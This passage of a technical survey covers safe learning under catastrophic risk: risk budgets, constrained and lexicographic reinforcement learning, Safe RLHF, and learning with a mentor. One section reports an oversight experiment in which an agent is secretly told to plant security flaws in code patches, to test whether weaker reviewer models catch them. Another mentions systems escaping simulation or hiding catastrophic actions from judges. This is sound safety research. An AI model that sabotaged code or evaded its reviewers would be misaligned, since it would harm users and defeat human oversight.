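and they prove that no safe algorithm can do better. If s = 0.01, s* = 0.5 and T = 1,000,000, this is 2,200, whereas a bound of √T/s would be 100,000. A barely safe starting policy is therefore less of a handicap than it seemed, as long as a much safer one exists. (Learners that start without any known safe policy need other help, such as a mentor.)

### Conservative bandits

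A company testing new website designs has a natural safe default policy, its current design. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) requires that, at every moment, the learner's total mean reward stay above a fixed fraction of what the default would have earned by then.

Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round and the company can tolerate a 10% loss. The learner must then average at least 0.45, so each round with the default adds 0.05 to its budget. An untested design might earn nothing, which would use up 0.45, so the learner can try one after nine rounds with the default. As it gathers evidence that a design is good, the design's worst plausible result improves, and each trial uses less of the budget.

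The timing of these trials greatly affects regret. One simple strategy uses the default until it has enough budget for an ordinary bandit algorithm to run safely to the end. Over n rounds, this can multiply regret by about 1/0.05 = 20. Wu and colleagues' algorithm instead returns to the default only when the next trial could exceed the budget. With K alternative designs, it adds a term of order K/0.05 = 20K, up to logarithmic factors, to the usual √(Kn). This term becomes negligible over many rounds, and Wu and colleagues prove that some added regret of this kind is unavoidable.

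This is again a netted constraint, although the learner must accumulate gains before it can incur losses. The constraint works because one trial can lose at most 0.45. If a trial could lose 1,000, the constraint would permit that loss after about 20,000 rounds with the default, even though earlier good performance does not make a catastrophe acceptable.

The constraint also applies to mean rewards, so an unlucky streak can take actual revenue below the limit. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) has the same limitation. Its method lets the designer grant a starting reserve for exploration and uses old data to improve the estimates without counting past rewards towards the budget.

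### When an adversary controls the costs

Regret bounds often hold even when an adversary chooses the losses. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) proved that this robustness does not extend to costs. Its counterexample is a repeated game in which the learner chooses a row, an opponent simultaneously chooses a column, and the learner's average cost must end up no higher than 0.

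| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | Reward 1, cost −1 | Reward 1, cost 1 |
| Bottom row | Reward 0, cost −1 | Reward −1, cost −1 |

If the opponent chooses each column half the time, a learner that always plays the top row earns 1 per round at an average cost of 0. The opponent can prevent any learner from matching this:

1. It plays the right column until the learner's share of top-row choices falls to three quarters or less. If that never happens, the learner's average cost stays above 0.5 and breaks the cap.
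2. It then plays the left column for the same number of rounds and goes back to step 1.

At the end of each cycle, the opponent has used both columns equally, so always playing the top row would have been allowed and would have earned 1 per round. But the learner has spent at least an eighth of all rounds on the bottom row, so its average reward is at most 7/8, however many cycles are played. The learner had to be careful because the later, harmless rounds might never have come. Learners that minimise CVaR face the same difficulty with adversarial losses.

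Mannor and colleagues also found the best guarantee a learner can achieve under a single constraint. In this game, that guarantee is a reward of 1 − q, where q is the share of rounds in which the opponent plays right. When q is one half, the learner can guarantee only half of what it could have earned with hindsight.

Later work instead compares the learner with a weaker benchmark. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) uses policies that stay within budget over every stretch of K rounds, not just over the whole run. This excludes policies that greatly exceed the budget and compensate much later. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) guarantees sublinear violation when an adversary chooses the constraints, but measures regret against only a fraction of the best reward.

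### A budget for the chance of catastrophe

For a catastrophe, the limit should apply to the probability that it ever happens. If that limit is 1% over 10,000 decisions, an equal split allows each decision a probability of 0.01/10,000 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

The split works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). The sum is never too low, because it counts any overlap more than once. This holds whether or not the events are independent, so the total chance here is at most 1%. It is 0.995% if the 10,000 decisions are independent, and 0.0001% if they share a hidden flaw and fail together or not at all.

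The next table applies this limit to the three policies that had the same mean loss and the same CVaR per decision. A catastrophe is a loss of 1,000 or more.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe per decision | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.00000001 |
| Union bound over 10,000 decisions | 0 | 10% | 0.01% |
| Within the 1% budget | Yes | No | Yes |

Policy B uses ten times its allowance on every decision, and its actual chance of catastrophe, about 9.5%, is far above the limit. Policy C passes easily even though its losses are 1,000,000, because the budget does not depend on how far a loss exceeds the threshold. A designer who cares about this difference in severity needs a separate, smaller budget for the larger loss.

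An equal split can be wasteful. Suppose 100 of the decisions each offer a valuable option with a 0.00005 chance of catastrophe, and the other 9,900 each carry a 0.0000001 chance. The equal split forbids all 100 valuable options because each is 50 times over its limit. But taking all of them would create a risk of about 0.5%, and the other decisions would add about 0.1%, so the total would stay well under 1%.

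With adaptive spending, the system calculates the chance of catastrophe before each decision, given everything that has happened so far, and deducts it from the remaining budget. If the deductions never total more than 1%, the expected number of catastrophes is at most 0.01, so the chance of at least one is also at most 1%.

However, the budget can run out. If a valuable option appears in every tenth decision and the system always takes it, the system uses up the 1% budget after about 1,960 decisions. For the other 8,000 or so, it may use only options with no risk at all, and there may not be any. A better rule reserves enough of the budget for ordinary decisions and takes a risky option only if its value per unit of risk is above a threshold. Like λ, that threshold sets how much value is needed to justify a given amount of harm.

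Adaptive allocation also depends more on the risk estimates than an equal split does. A system that looks for options with low estimated risk will tend to find those whose risk it has underestimated. If the true chances are ten times the estimates, a 1% risk budget allows a 10% chance of catastrophe. An equal split has the same weakness but gives the system less freedom to concentrate its risk where the estimates are worst. Directly checking a rate of one in a million would take millions of trials without a failure.

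If nobody knows how long the run will last, the allowances have to shrink over time. Wu and colleagues use δ/(2t²) at round t to limit the total chance that one of their statistical bounds fails. These terms never total more than about 0.82δ, however long the run. With a 1% catastrophe budget, the same schedule would allow a 0.5% chance of catastrophe on the first decision but only a one in 20 billion chance on the 10,000th. A system with any constant risk per decision, however small, will eventually exceed a fixed budget.

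The failure probability δ in a zero-violation theorem also counts against the budget. With probability up to δ, the margins of error are wrong, and the theorem then guarantees nothing about what the learner does. If δ is 5%, it is already five times the 1% limit.

### Capping conditional value-at-risk

A designer can also cap the tail of each option's losses and choose the option with the best average among those within the cap. Chang, Zhu and Tan (2020) study this version of the bandit problem in *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for Gaussian CVaR Bandits*, building on a formulation by Kagrecha and colleagues. An arm is feasible if its CVaR is within the cap, and the best arm is the feasible one with the lowest mean loss. An infeasible arm is a "deceiver" if its mean loss is no higher than the best arm's, because a learner that compares only averages would have no reason to avoid it.

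With a CVaR cap of 5 at α = 0.1%, policy A (CVaR 1) is feasible. Policy B (CVaR 10) is a deceiver because it exceeds the cap but has the same mean as A. At α = 5% the two policies also have the same CVaR, so any cap either allows both or excludes both.

Chang and colleagues keep three separate totals:

- Suboptimality regret counts plays of feasible arms with worse means, weighted by the difference in means.
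- Infeasibility regret counts plays of infeasible arms, weighted by how far their CVaR exceeds the cap. Each play of B adds 5.
- Risk regret applies when no arm is feasible, and measures how much riskier the learner's choices are than the least risky arm.

Their learner uses Thompson sampling. In each round it draws a plausible mean and variance for every arm, sets aside the arms whose CVaR would exceed the cap if those values were true, and plays the remaining arm with the lowest mean. If none remains, it plays the arm with the lowest CVaR. At the end it reports whether any arm appeared feasible.

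This cap applies only to what the learner eventually chooses. The algorithm plays every arm once at the start, including the infeasible ones, as many CVaR bandit algorithms do, and it has no safe policy to fall back on.

### Limits on harm from language models

Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University introduced in 2023, applied the CMDP approach to language models. It trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm. Fine-tuning then maximises reward minus λ times cost, and λ rises whenever the average cost is above the cap.

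The cost model gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores, so harmless responses can offset harmful ones. For example, a cap of 0 allows one response that scores 10 if ten others score −1, because the scores sum to 0.

A more recent method applies a similar penalty weight, λ, after training, while the system is in use. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), a capable agent proposes several actions and rates their usefulness. A group of weaker models then scores each action. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default. The system takes the action whose usefulness minus λ times its penalty is highest. λ rises after each harmful action and falls slightly after each safe one.

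They tested this on 300 real software issues. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten reviewers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each saw the patch and four random files from the project.

| | Flawed patches deployed | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious default | 0% | 12.0% |
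| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the rate of flawed patches close to its target but lost most of the benefit of the thorough patches. With a 5% target, the system solved about half as many issues as without oversight, and its solve rate was only 2.3 percentage points above the default.

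The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. The impossibility result of Mannor and colleagues does not apply because the guarantee covers only harm, not regret, and assumes that the default is harmless in every situation. The proof uses the same link between λ and violation as before. Once λ is high enough, the system always takes the default, so neither λ nor the excess harm can keep rising. The controller also has to find out whether each action was harmful. Bounded delays in that feedback add only a temporary error.

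But the method limits a long-run average, so safe actions again offset harmful ones. In the software test, one flawed patch raised λ by 0.285 and each safe patch lowered it by 0.015, so 19 safe patches offset one flawed patch. A 5% target over 300 issues amounts to 15 flawed patches.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. Suppose the target is one in a million. If λ starts at zero, the bound allows at least one catastrophe, however short the run. The designer can rule that out by starting λ high enough, but λ then falls by only a millionth of the step size after each safe action. For the guarantee to rule out an early catastrophe, the system would have to take the cautious default for its first million decisions.

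## Giving catastrophe absolute priority

A safety budget accepts any policy whose risk is within a set limit, so a system may take on more risk for a small benefit until it reaches that limit. Lexicographic priority is stricter. It ranks policies by their chance of catastrophe and uses benefits only to break ties, as a dictionary compares the second letters of two words only if the first letters match.

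Let p be a policy's chance of causing a catastrophe over a whole run, and b its expected benefit. Policy 1 ranks above policy 2 if p₁ < p₂, or if p₁ = p₂ and b₁ > b₂. No amount of benefit can make up for an increase in p, however small.

### The missing axiom

Expected-utility theory requires preferences to be complete, transitive, independent and continuous. Lexicographic priority meets all of these except continuity. It satisfies independence, which CVaR violates, because mixing two policies with the same third policy shrinks their differences in p and b by the same factor without changing the sign of either. A system that follows lexicographic priority therefore has no reason to abandon its plan partway through a run, whereas a system minimising static CVaR may have one.

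Under the continuity axiom, if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then a lottery between X and Z is also better than Y if the chance of Z is low enough. Suppose X brings a benefit of 1 at no risk, Y brings nothing at no risk, and Z is a certain catastrophe. Lexicographic priority violates the axiom because it ranks Y above every lottery that includes Z, even if the chance of Z is one in a trillion trillion.

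In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed what is left without continuity. Preferences that satisfy the other axioms still have a numerical representation, but it consists of a list of utilities compared in order, not a single utility. A short argument shows why one number per policy is not enough:

1. For each value of p, take two policies with that chance of catastrophe and benefits of 0 and 1. Their scores must differ, which leaves a gap between them.
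2. Gaps for different values of p cannot overlap, because every policy with a lower p must score above every policy with a higher p.
3. Each gap contains at least one fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so there are not enough fractions for all the gaps.

### Two policies that nearly tie

Under strict priority, a cautious policy with a 0.0000010000 chance of catastrophe and no benefit ranks above a useful policy that has a 0.0000010001 chance but would save 1,000 lives. The useful policy would cause one extra catastrophe in every 10 billion runs, a relative increase in risk of 0.01%.

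No realistic test could tell them apart. After n runs of each policy, the standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is about √(2p/n). With p at one in a million, reducing this error to 10⁻¹⁰ takes

n = 2 × 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻²⁰ = 2 × 10¹⁴ runs

of each policy. Even then, the comparison would point to the wrong policy about 16% of the time. The runs would also include about 200 million catastrophes per policy, so they would have to take place in a simulator, and the simulator's own estimate of the risk would have to be accurate to within about 0.01%.

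In practice, estimated risks almost never tie exactly, so the benefits almost never affect the choice. When several policies have similar risks, strict priority picks the one with the lowest estimate, even though the difference may be only noise.

### The same ranking from a finite penalty

For a finite set of policies, a designer can get the same ranking from an ordinary score, b − Mp, where M is a penalty for catastrophe. Any M greater than the largest difference in benefit divided by the smallest non-zero difference in risk is large enough. Here that ratio is 1,000/10⁻¹⁰ = 10¹³.

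| Penalty M | Score of cautious policy | Score of useful policy | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | −1,000,000 | −999,100 | Useful |
| 10¹³ | −10,000,000 | −10,000,000 | Tie |
| 10¹⁴ | −100,000,000 | −100,009,000 | Cautious |

Choosing the cautious policy therefore means treating the catastrophe as at least as bad as the loss of ten trillion lives, more than 1,000 times the number of people now alive. Someone who counts all future generations might accept that figure, but they would still be assigning the catastrophe a finite penalty, so they should switch to the useful policy if it would save enough lives.

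The equivalence fails for infinite sets of policies, where differences in risk can be arbitrarily small. It also depends on knowing how large the benefits can get. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a weighted sum of rewards does not guarantee priority, because a less important task can still dominate if its rewards are large enough. Their method assigns a value of minus infinity to any action that does too badly on a more important task. This produces a single reward function, but it does not contradict the argument above because minus infinity is not a real number.

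### The argument from risk

Philosophers have debated the same structure in absolute moral rules, such as Elizabeth Anscombe's view that knowingly punishing an innocent person is wrong whatever the consequences. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked how such a rule should treat an act that might break it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended the problem to every theory on which some considerations outweigh any quantity of others, and considered three answers.

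If any chance of breaking the rule makes an act wrong, almost every act is wrong, because almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero. Ranking options by risk is slightly more lenient, since it always permits the least risky one, but it can still be absurdly demanding. Huemer gives the example of a donor who thinks that great art outweighs any number of modest improvements in people's lives. As long as more money for art schools might produce one more masterpiece, the donor can't give anything to the poor. Similarly, a system with strict priority would put all its resources into ever smaller reductions in risk.

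If instead only certainty makes an act wrong, the rule almost never applies.

The remaining answer is to set a probability threshold above which no benefit can justify the risk. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney sets out Smith and Jackson's objection. Two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. The marksman may kill a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person, and does not know whether the skiers realise what they are doing. Suppose the threshold is 10% and each skier has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. Each shot is permissible on its own, but shooting both skiers is forbidden because the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 17%.

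A threshold can also imply that two acts are wrong separately but right together. Suppose Huemer's donor can support two artists, and each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold. Either gift alone would be wrong, because the money would do more good among the poor. But both gifts together raise the chance of a masterpiece above the threshold, so the donor ought to make both.

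### Thresholds for plans, people and single choices

An obvious fix is to apply the threshold to a whole plan, as a safety budget does when it divides a total risk across decisions. Huemer objects that this would rule out any criminal justice system in a large society. Suppose the threshold is 10% and each conviction has a 0.01% chance of punishing an innocent person. The chance of at least one wrongful conviction passes 10% after about 1,050 convictions and is close to 100% after a million. It is also unclear whose acts should count toward the total. If everyone's acts count, the standard of proof rises each time another jury convicts. If only a person's own acts count, two members of the same jury may need different standards because one has served before.

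Societies tolerate some wrongful convictions, which suggests that few people give avoiding them absolute priority. This objection to absolute priority is weaker for catastrophes. If nobody could recover from the harm, a cap on its total probability is reasonable, and the cap should cover everyone's acts. For an AI system, a single cap must cover all copies combined.

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, a 2008 reply to Jackson and Smith, considers how a threshold view could handle such cases. Huemer discusses a version that limits the risk to each individual instead of the total risk. This version can't replace a limit on catastrophe. With a 10% threshold, it forbids a soldier to shoot one person who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, but it allows the soldier to destroy one of ten cities at random, killing a million innocent people, because each inhabitant's risk is only 10%.

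Tarsney uses stochastic dominance to set the threshold in a principled way. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose keeping a promise is infinitely good and breaking one is infinitely bad. Then someone who may have promised to help a friend, but would rather watch a game, must help if the chance of having promised is at least 50%.

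That result depends on the infinite value of keeping the promise. Avoiding catastrophe has no such value. If a risky policy brings a benefit of 1,000 whenever it causes no catastrophe, and a safe policy brings nothing, the safe policy does not dominate at any risk below 100%. Tarsney notes that enough uncertainty about everything else that affects an option's value can bring the threshold close to zero. But the limit on risk would then depend on how uncertain the agent is about other matters.

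Tarsney replies to the skier case that absolute rules apply only to single choices, so if each shot is permissible, firing both is too. He accepts the awkward consequence that if one bullet would kill both skiers, the marksman may fire it only if shooting them separately is also possible. For catastrophes, this reply permits too much risk, since 10,000 permissible choices that each carry a 0.01% risk together carry a 63% chance of disaster.

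Another approach is to ignore very small risks. Barrington (2022) calls this "discounting" in *Deontological decision theory*, and Lee-Stronach (2020) combines it with multidimensional utilities like Hausner's in *Moral priorities under risk*. If the cutoff is one in 100,000, both the cautious and the useful policy count as free of risk, so the useful one ranks higher. But ignored risks add up too, so the cutoff has to apply to the total risk over a whole run.

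Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, argue that one can answer the critics using orthodox expected-utility theory. One way to give catastrophe priority within that theory is to put an upper limit on the total value of ordinary benefits. Suppose the limit is 1,000 units, however many people benefit, and a catastrophe does 1,000,000 units of harm. No ordinary benefit can then justify a certain catastrophe, or even a 0.2% chance of one. A one-in-a-million chance has an expected harm of only 1 unit, so a modest benefit can justify it. The drawback of the limit is that additional benefits eventually count for almost nothing.

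Huemer's own solution is simpler. If a violation that is sure to happen has a finite weight W, then a violation with probability p has weight pW. This is the penalty M again, and it handles near-ties sensibly. It seems the best of these answers, though designers still have to decide how large W should be.

### Slack

Designers of lexicographic algorithms usually count near-ties as ties, within a tolerance called slack. With a slack of one in a billion, the useful policy counts as tied with the cautious one on risk, so the algorithm chooses it for its greater benefit.

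Slack weakens the priority and can make choices inconsistent. Suppose the slack is 1 in a million and a system has three options.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk policy | 1.0 in a million | 0 |
| Medium-risk policy | 1.8 in a million | 10 |
| High-risk policy | 2.6 in a million | 20 |

In pairwise comparisons, medium beats low and high beats medium, because the risks in each pair are close enough to count as tied. But low beats high, because their risks differ by more than the slack, so the preferences form a cycle.

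Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the cycle by measuring slack from the best available policy. They keep every policy whose value for the top objective is within the slack of the best, then narrow that set in the same way for each later objective. With all three options available, this rule picks the medium-risk policy. If the low-risk policy becomes unavailable, the baseline rises to 1.8 in a million and the rule picks the high-risk policy. The system's choice between two policies therefore depends on a third that it picks in neither case, and anyone who removes the safest option makes the system accept a higher risk.

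Slack on single actions also adds up. Skalse and colleagues prove that, after learning, a slack of τ per action can reduce performance on the top objective by up to τ/(1 − γ), where a reward's value is multiplied by γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, the total loss can be 100 times the slack.

### Learning with ranked objectives

Reinforcement learning with lexicographic objectives dates back to at least 1998, when Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári published an algorithm for it. Skalse and colleagues generalised that algorithm and proved that their version converges. In each state, the learner chooses an action as follows:

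1. It estimates the total future reward of every action, separately for each objective.
2. It discards actions whose estimate for the top objective is more than τ below the best.
3. It repeats this with the next objective, using only the actions that remain.
4. It picks at random from the final set. Occasionally it skips these steps and tries any action at all, in order to explore.

The proof of convergence to a lexicographically optimal policy requires τ to be smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions. This presumably means the smallest nonzero gap, since ties would otherwise make the condition impossible to meet. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that designers generally can't know this gap in advance.

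The learner must also try every action in every state infinitely often. Skalse and colleagues state that their algorithms learn a safe final policy but do not guarantee safety during training. If a single action can cause an irreparable catastrophe, the learner has to train in a simulator.

They also describe a gradient method for neural networks. It improves each objective while using Lagrange multipliers to penalise any loss on more important ones, much as constrained MDPs use them to penalise harm. The designer does not have to choose a cap on harm, which helps if nobody knows how safe a system can be in a given environment.

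Skalse and colleagues compared three lexicographic algorithms with three constrained ones on simulated tasks, running each algorithm ten times per task. In a grid with unsafe squares, where random moves sometimes pushed the agent off course, one lexicographic algorithm was the safest but earned no reward. The other two lexicographic algorithms were about as safe as the safer of the constrained algorithms and earned the most reward.

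In a simulation of a busy road junction, all the algorithms had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but they learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues say that the lexicographic algorithms "fail gracefully" because they improve a lower-priority objective when the top-priority one is too difficult. This is a bad way to fail when the harm is catastrophic, because a system that can't find a safe policy pursues its other goals anyway. A cap would at least show that no available policy is acceptable.

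### LexiSafe

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids dangerous exploration by training only on existing data. Training first minimises expected cost and then maximises reward. A further constraint keeps the new policy close to the one that produced the data, because the learner can't reliably judge actions the data do not cover.

Despite its name, LexiSafe does not give safety strict priority, because its reward phase only requires expected cost to stay below a budget. A policy just inside the limit can therefore rank above a much safer one that earns slightly less reward. The next table compares LexiSafe with two of the other methods that Yang and colleagues tested. It gives averages over two sets of simulated robot tasks. The cost limit is 1.

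| | Reward, Safety Gymnasium | Cost, Safety Gymnasium | Reward, Bullet Safety Gym | Cost, Bullet Safety Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

All three stay within the limit on average, and LexiSafe earns the most reward. Strict priority would choose FISOR on both sets. On Safety Gymnasium, that choice would lower reward by 0.31, about 40% of what LSPC-O earns, to reduce cost by 0.01. This is the near-tie problem in real data, and it helps explain why practical methods use budgets.

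Yang and colleagues also tested a version with several ranked costs on a driving simulator. This version first reduced crashes, then speeding, and finally increased reward while keeping both costs within their limits. A standard method using a weighted sum of the same objectives failed to produce a satisfactory policy, even when crashes were weighted up to 5,000 times as heavily as speeding. The equivalence between lexicographic priority and a large penalty still holds, because it concerns the best possible policies, and a learner with limited data may not find the best policy for a given penalty. A very large weight also magnifies errors in the learner's cost estimates.

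The theoretical guarantee needs a great deal of data. To bring both the excess cost and the lost reward below ε, the bound requires on the order of T⁴/ε² samples, multiplied by factors for the size of the neural network and how well the data cover the new policy's behaviour. Here T is the effective length of a run, 1/(1 − γ), which is 200 for the discount factor of γ = 0.995 used in the experiments. If ε = 0.01 and the other factors are 1, the bound is 1.6 × 10¹³ samples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds may be loose and that coverage is hard to check. Coverage is an especially serious problem for catastrophes, because records of normal operation may not contain any.

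### Regret for lexicographic bandits

In a lexicographic bandit, each arm has a separate mean for every objective. Alihan Hüyük and Cem Tekin defined regret for this problem as a list with one entry per objective. They proved that the best achievable worst-case regret is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, where T is the number of decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, T^(2/3) is about 460, while the √T of ordinary bandits is 100.

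The entries for less important objectives can be misleading, because a dangerous arm may score higher on those objectives than the best arm. Suppose the best arm has a mean harm of 0.1 and a mean benefit of 0.5, and another arm has a mean harm of 0.2 and a mean benefit of 0.9. Each play of the second arm adds 0.1 to the regret for harm but subtracts 0.4 from the regret for benefit. A stricter definition counts regret for benefit only in rounds where the chosen arm ties with the best arm on harm, so dangerous plays cannot reduce it.

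Under either definition, as with CVaR regret, a learner whose regret for harm is sublinear may still play dangerous arms many times.

More recent work extends lexicographic learning to MDPs. Yang and colleagues credit Xue and colleagues (2025) with the first bound on the number of samples it needs. The bound is of order d²T⁴/ε², where d is the number of features, T is the number of steps in an episode, and ε is the difference to be resolved. If that difference is 10⁻¹⁰, the factor 1/ε² alone is 10²⁰.

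### Christiano's benchmark

Paul Christiano proposed a different kind of priority in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian.

In his model, an agent acts over a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript of everything the agent observed and did, along with a reward between 0 and 1. During training, an "oracle" can judge whether any transcript, even an invented one, is catastrophic, so training can begin before the agent acts in the real world. The agent can't consult the oracle while acting. If a real episode is catastrophic, the agent fails immediately.

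Christiano measured performance by the probability of a catastrophic failure and by the total reward if none occurs. The benchmark is the best policy, within some class, that never makes a catastrophic decision. Ordinary regret would compare the agent with the best policy of any kind, including one that earns more by accepting a small chance of disaster.

The oracle should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in response to plausible observations. This requirement avoids much of the problem of risk. A careful driver always has some chance of hitting a pedestrian, but can reliably avoid speeding past houses. If the remaining one-in-a-million risks of the cautious and useful policies come from bad luck, neither policy acts catastrophically, and the useful one is the better benchmark.

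The definition therefore does not count some disasters. It also assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. A commenter on the post pointed out that no such policy can exist if the oracle depends only on outcomes and the environment can do anything, since some environments produce a disaster regardless of the agent's actions.

With unlimited access to the oracle, a learner can meet the benchmark by repeating two steps before every episode:

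1. It searches all possible environments for one in which it would act catastrophically.
2. If it finds one, it adds the transcript to its training data with a reward of −1 and searches again.

Christiano argued that this process must end if the underlying learning algorithm is competent. The number of catastrophic transcripts it has to learn from is at most the time needed to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. But the search is far too large to carry out, because an episode with 100 yes-or-no observations has about 10³⁰ possible sequences.

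Adversarial training replaces the exhaustive search with a second AI system, which earns a reward for finding situations where the agent acts catastrophically. The agent starts a real episode once this adversary has failed in a set number of attempts, though the adversary may still have missed a catastrophe. Christiano thought the approach had serious problems and could not work alone. He also warned that a powerful system's catastrophic actions might look harmless to a human judge, so the oracle would have to be a team of people and AI systems more capable than the system in training.

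A later post, *Online Learning 2*, describes conditions under which a bandit learner can avoid catastrophes, but says they are hard to meet. One is a separate training phase in which failures do no real damage. This condition fails if the system can escape its simulation.

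## Irreparable losses and learning by asking for help

The oracle in Christiano's model can recognise a catastrophe in an invented transcript, so an agent can learn about disasters without causing any. An agent with no oracle or other source of information can find out whether an untried action is fatal only by trying it. Several theories let the agent ask a mentor, which is a person or policy that shows what it would do in the agent's place.

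### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions. One leads to a state with high reward forever and the other to a state with low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which.

Suppose each round gives a reward of 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and the agent picks the first action with probability p. Its expected regret over T rounds is (1 − p)(T − 1) if that action leads to Heaven and p(T − 1) if it leads to Hell. For every p, the larger of these is at least (T − 1)/2. No algorithm can avoid this, because the agent learns where the action leads only after making a choice it can't reverse.

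Standard exploration methods do badly in such environments. Kosoy (2019) observes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment ends up "destroyed" or "incapacitated" with probability 1.

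Some definitions of regret miss the problem because they compare the agent with a reference policy only from the state the agent has already reached. Once the agent is in Hell, all its actions are equally good, so it has no further regret.

### The product of payoffs

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe. In each round the agent sees an input, such as an X-ray, and either chooses an action or asks a mentor. If it asks, the mentor's action takes effect and the agent sees that action. The payoff, μₜ, is the chance that the action causes no catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before.

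The product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe. This follows from the chain rule of probability and doesn't require the rounds to be independent. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

Regret compares the agent with the mentor on the same inputs:

regret = ln Π μₜ(mentor's action) − ln Π μₜ(agent's action),

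where both products run over rounds 1 to T. If expected regret is 0.01, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is on average at least 99% of the mentor's. If it is 0.5, the figure is 61%. The logarithms make this a stricter measure than the plain difference between the two products. When the mentor's own chance of getting through the run is close to zero, the plain difference can't be much above zero, however reckless the agent is.

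Plaut and colleagues require this total to go to zero as T grows, so regret must be subconstant. Sublinear regret would be far too weak. If the agent adds a risk of 1/√T in every round, the average added risk goes to zero as T grows, but the total does not. Over 1,000,000 rounds, the agent adds only 0.001 per round, but the total is 1,000 and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−1,000).

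### Why a few questions are not enough

An agent that asks in every round has no regret but never becomes self-sufficient. The aim is therefore a sublinear number of queries, so that the share of rounds with a query shrinks to zero. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general. If an algorithm makes at most Q queries on average, its worst-case regret is at least of order

L√(T/(Q + 1)),

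where L limits how fast risks can change between similar inputs. If Q is sublinear, this grows without limit. Even with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe, there are environments in which the agent's chance of avoiding one falls to zero as T grows.

The proof constructs a problem in which each answer is useful only for a narrow range of inputs:

1. Inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. The interval consists of f equal sections.
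2. There are two actions. In each section one of them is perfectly safe, and which one it is varies from section to section without any pattern.
3. The other action is safe at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where its payoff is 1 − L/(2f). Its average payoff in the section is 1 − L/(4f).
4. Both actions are safe at every boundary, so the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the next. In a section without a query, the agent has to guess and is wrong about half the time.

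The number of sections is about √(QT), which is larger than Q but smaller than T. Suppose L = 1, T = 1,000,000 and the agent makes 10,000 queries. There are then 100,000 sections, and the agent makes no queries in at least 90% of them. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times, with an average loss of 2.5 in a million per wrong guess. Its regret is about 1.1, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 32%. With only 100 queries, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million.

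With more sections, the agent would have to guess more often, but each wrong guess would cause a smaller loss. With T sections, the total loss would be only about L/8, no matter how long the run is. The proof works because √(QT) sections are too many for the agent to learn but few enough that its mistakes add up.

This is a worst-case result. Real tasks usually have more of a pattern than the worst-case task, and the positive results assume such a pattern.

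### What the agent must be able to assume

*Local generalization* is the assumption that connects different inputs. For any inputs x and x′, taking the mentor's action for x′ when the input is really x lowers the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on X-rays. If a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot, they can probably also ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and position. If L = 1 and two inputs are 0.01 apart, using the mentor's action for one on the other adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

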